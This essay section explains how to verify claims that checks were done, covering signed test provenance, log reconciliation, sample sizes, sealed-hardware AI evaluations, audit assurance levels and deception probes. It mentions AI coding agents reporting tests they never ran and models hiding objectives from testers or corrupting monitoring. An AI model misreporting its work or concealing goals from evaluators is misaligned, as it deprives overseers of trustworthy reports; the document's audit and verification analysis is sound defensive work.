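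How far a signed record can be trusted depends on who can access the signing key. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades provenance, the record of who built a piece of software, by what process and from what inputs. At the first level in SLSA's *Build*, the record exists but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At the second, a hosted platform generates and signs it, so forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. That is enough to deter an employee who could be fired. At the third, the platform also prevents the build steps written by the software's team from accessing the signing key.

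These levels cover builds, but the same distinction applies to tests. A test record signed by the engineer's own laptop is little better evidence than a tick, because the engineer can run a program on it that signs an invented pass.

### Which false answers still get through

| False "yes" to "All tests passed" | Would the automatic comparison stop it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the tests | Yes, there is no record |
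| The tests ran on an earlier version | Yes, the hashes differ |
| The tests failed | Yes, if the layout requires a return code of zero |
| Somebody edited the record afterwards | Yes, the signature no longer fits |
| Somebody forged the record | Only if they can't reach the key |
| Somebody loosened the layout | Only if a change to the layout needs a second person's approval |
| The engineer deleted a failing test | Not unless the layout protects the test files |
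| The tests don't cover the claim | No |

The software therefore catches most lapses caused by fatigue or carelessness. Most of the remaining ones take effort to commit or concern the quality of the test. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends two-person review for changes to the rules that the software enforces. That review is another sign-off with the usual weaknesses, but rules change far less often than code, so there are fewer reviews to do properly.

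Some steps, such as a security audit, have no return code. In-toto allows a person to carry out such a step and sign for it. The signature proves that somebody used the auditor's key, but not that the auditor read the code. The layout can require several people to sign, which helps only as far as they work independently.

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose standard, machine-readable risk labels for AI systems, and warn that developers could fill them with flattering results from hand-picked tests. They distinguish between the integrity and the truthfulness of a signed record. A digital signature guarantees integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the values since the signing, but it can't guarantee that the evaluation behind them used a representative test set that nobody had manipulated, which is what they mean by truthfulness.

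The paper proposes that independent auditors re-run each evaluation on the same data, using hashes to confirm that the data hasn't changed. This would expose an invented score but not a hand-picked test set, which would produce the same flattering score again. The paper also suggests random spot checks of how the live system behaves, which have a better chance of exposing a hand-picked test set.

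Audit trails for AI coding agents have the same limit. A signed test record would have stopped an agent from reporting a test that it never ran, but it would not have exposed the problem with the rewritten version of *make*, which passed every test the agents had written yet could build little beyond a simple program.

### Comparing answers with a trace the signer doesn't control

Many checks can't produce a signed record because a person does them by looking or asking. The next best option is reconciliation, which means comparing the answers with a trace the work leaves in a system the signer can't edit. The NRC did this when it compared nuclear plant logs with door records.

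The firewall keeps its own log, which can be checked against the answer to the internet item. If the engineer ran the script on T7, the log should show 12 blocked attempts from T7 between 09:12 and 09:15. Missing entries suggest that the engineer skipped the test. The log may also show a run that the checklist doesn't mention, such as one at 08:40 in which two addresses responded, which would suggest that somebody left out a bad result.

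A missing trace doesn't prove that an answer was false, because logs fail and clocks can be out of sync, so the first step is to ask the engineer. A matching trace may not prove that the work was done, either. Some sites fix a tag to each valve or fire extinguisher for staff to scan on their rounds, but the scan only proves that a person, or at least their scanner, was there, not that anybody looked at the equipment. Asking for the gauge reading as well would help, particularly if an instrument records the same pressure independently.

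#### How many answers to re-check

If checks leave no trace, someone can repeat a random sample of them, as the Gujarat trial did with unannounced repeats of pollution readings. If 10% of ticks are false and repeating a check always reveals a false one, a random sample of 22 ticks has a 9.8% chance (0.9^22) of containing no false ticks, and so about a 90% chance of catching at least one.

If a share p of ticks is false, a random sample of n ticks includes at least one false tick with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

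| Share of ticks that are false | Sample for a 90% chance of finding one | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

When there are many ticks, the total hardly affects how many need checking. The same 22 checks work for 1,000 ticks or a million, so sampling takes little work for big organisations. Smaller totals need slightly fewer checks, such as 19 for a 60-item form with six false ticks.

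Checking a sample of 22 will probably reveal false ticks if they are widespread, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Even if all 22 are sound, the true share of false ticks could be as high as about 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The number of ticks an auditor must check also depends on what the check can detect. Suppose again that 10% of ticks were made without a test, but that only 5% of machines have an open connection. An auditor who re-tests the machines will find a problem for only 0.5% of ticks, so a sample of 22 has about a 10% chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 90% would take 460 re-tests. An auditor who looks for each test's trace in the firewall log needs to check only 22 ticks for the same 90% chance.

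The sample also has to be spread across engineers. If one engineer in ten invents every answer and the rest invent none, a sample of 22 ticks has a 90% chance of including a false one when each tick comes from a different engineer, but only a 10% chance when they all come from the same engineer. Somebody other than the signers should draw the sample, after they have signed.

### Proving which AI model took which test

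Outsiders can rarely repeat an AI evaluation. The developer won't share the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a competitor could copy them, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the developer could train the model on them. Both may be using a third company's computers.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for this situation. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read or interfere with. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running inside, using a key that nobody can extract.

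The developer and the auditor each check that statement, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form. The sealed environment runs the test and releases a single overall score. The hardware signs a record that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions, and the record goes into a public log. When a customer uses the model in another sealed environment, the software compares the model's hash with the log and does not start if they differ.

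Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated them without the sealed environment for comparison.

| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
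| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Sealing the environment slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. The main penalty came from running without a GPU, which the technology Schnabl and colleagues chose doesn't support. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio fits an ordinary processor without sealing. Based on the prices in the paper's table, the sealed environment costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs that support sealing to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, but they haven't built one.

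METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens for one attempt at a task, which would take more than six months at the prototype's speed. For now, the method suits short question-and-answer tests, but the most worrying abilities show up mainly in long tasks.

The memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, which probably explains much of the lower score on the knowledge test. In a test for dangerous abilities, a lower score makes a model look safer. The protocol can prove that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but that doesn't make the two equally capable, and customers may be using the full one.

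Readers of the record also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such environments. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each reader choose which maker's proof to trust. It would also give thieves more chances to steal the weights or the questions, because breaking into one environment would be enough.

Even so, a working version would show whether the model that passed a release checklist is the model on sale, which is one of the hardest things to confirm. It would also prevent accidental mix-ups, such as attaching one model version's results to another. Readers would still have to trust the testers about how hard they tried.

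### Four levels of assurance

Proofs of this kind cover one test of one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. Each level gives auditors more to examine, and the paper describes what each would miss.

| Level | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
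|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The model, with safeguards on or off; some internal information; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that take skill to draw out; concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Also samples of training and test logs, safety documents, records of decisions and computer use, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
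| AAL-3 | Also the weights, the training data, detailed logs and internal safety communications, over several years | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident logs across all systems, and the hardware, with short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top levels.

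The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checklist answers. AAL-1 auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value, which works better for finding honest errors than for finding fraud. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, compare its release checklists with how staff say they make decisions, and test whether the deployed model is the one they examined. Repeating 22 evaluations would probably catch a company that misreports one in ten, but would have about an 80% chance of missing a company that misreports one in a hundred.

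Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit can give false assurance. An auditor may correctly find the main product well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally with fewer safeguards, or the company may give the product a new tool the week after the audit. They therefore want findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails, like the engineer's record with its "valid until" line. If a company withholds something without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as they may in financial auditing.

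Of METR's 2026 reviews, its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles AAL-1, while its 11-week investigation at Anthropic, with much deeper access, is closer to AAL-2. These matches are approximate, and readers wouldn't have to guess if the auditor stated the level. Sealed hardware was at an earlier stage in January, when Brundage and colleagues knew of a test involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, on small systems that weren't in real use.

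Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the proposal would also restrict auditors. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them, an arrangement similar to the central fund in the Gujarat trial.

### Claims that tests of behaviour can't settle

Even a complete audit trail of a well-chosen test may not support the answer given. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence of things that no record of a model's behaviour can establish.

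Different safety claims need different evidence. Behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, because one success proves it, and they are enough for limits on bias and robustness. They aren't enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive its users, because a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

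In the earlier arithmetic, a test that such a model always passes has a miss rate of one, so a "pass" leaves the odds unchanged. The argument is weaker for a model that conceals its objective imperfectly. If it slipped in one run out of 1,000, there would be a 95% chance of catching it in 3,000 runs, provided somebody recognised the slip. Seth and Sankarapu's "cannot" is strictly right only for perfect concealment, but nobody knows how well a model conceals its objective before testing it.

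They recommend adding evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity as it answers. In a study they cite, which used staged deception, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one in 1,000 answers were deceptive in real use, a probe that accurate would raise about ten false alarms for every real catch, so it would be useful for choosing what to investigate but not for certifying a model as honest.

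Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are too immature to support the claim alone. The methods also need access to the weights, which outside evaluators don't usually get. Until that changes, a checklist item such as "the model has no hidden objectives: yes" has no good answer. The developer could replace it with "we ran these tests and found no sign of hidden objectives", which somebody can verify.

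### What the logs expose

An audit trail detailed enough to prove that a check took place also reveals confidential information. An AI developer's training logs contain trade secrets, and transcripts may contain users' private messages. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, where a small "clean team" studies confidential files in an isolated room or computer system and reports only its conclusions. Different auditors could also examine different parts, so that no auditor sees everything. Outsiders then have to trust the auditors' summary, as readers of METR's redacted November review did.

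For staff, the drawback is surveillance. A door log that shows whether a technician entered the pump room also shows how long they spent at lunch. People object to this, as the three doctors who withdrew from the emergency-department study showed. An organisation can limit the intrusion by logging the equipment instead of the person where possible, restricting who may search the logs, and using them only to verify checks. If managers start using the door log to discipline people for long lunches, staff will find ways to avoid being logged.

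Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence, as Boeing's 30-day limit on factory video did in the door-plug case. The FDA requires a factory to keep supporting data, including time stamps, user names and instrument details, for as long as it keeps the result. A log of the connection test on T7 might be disposable a few months after the evaluation, but the record of four bolts in an airliner should be kept for as long as the aircraft flies.
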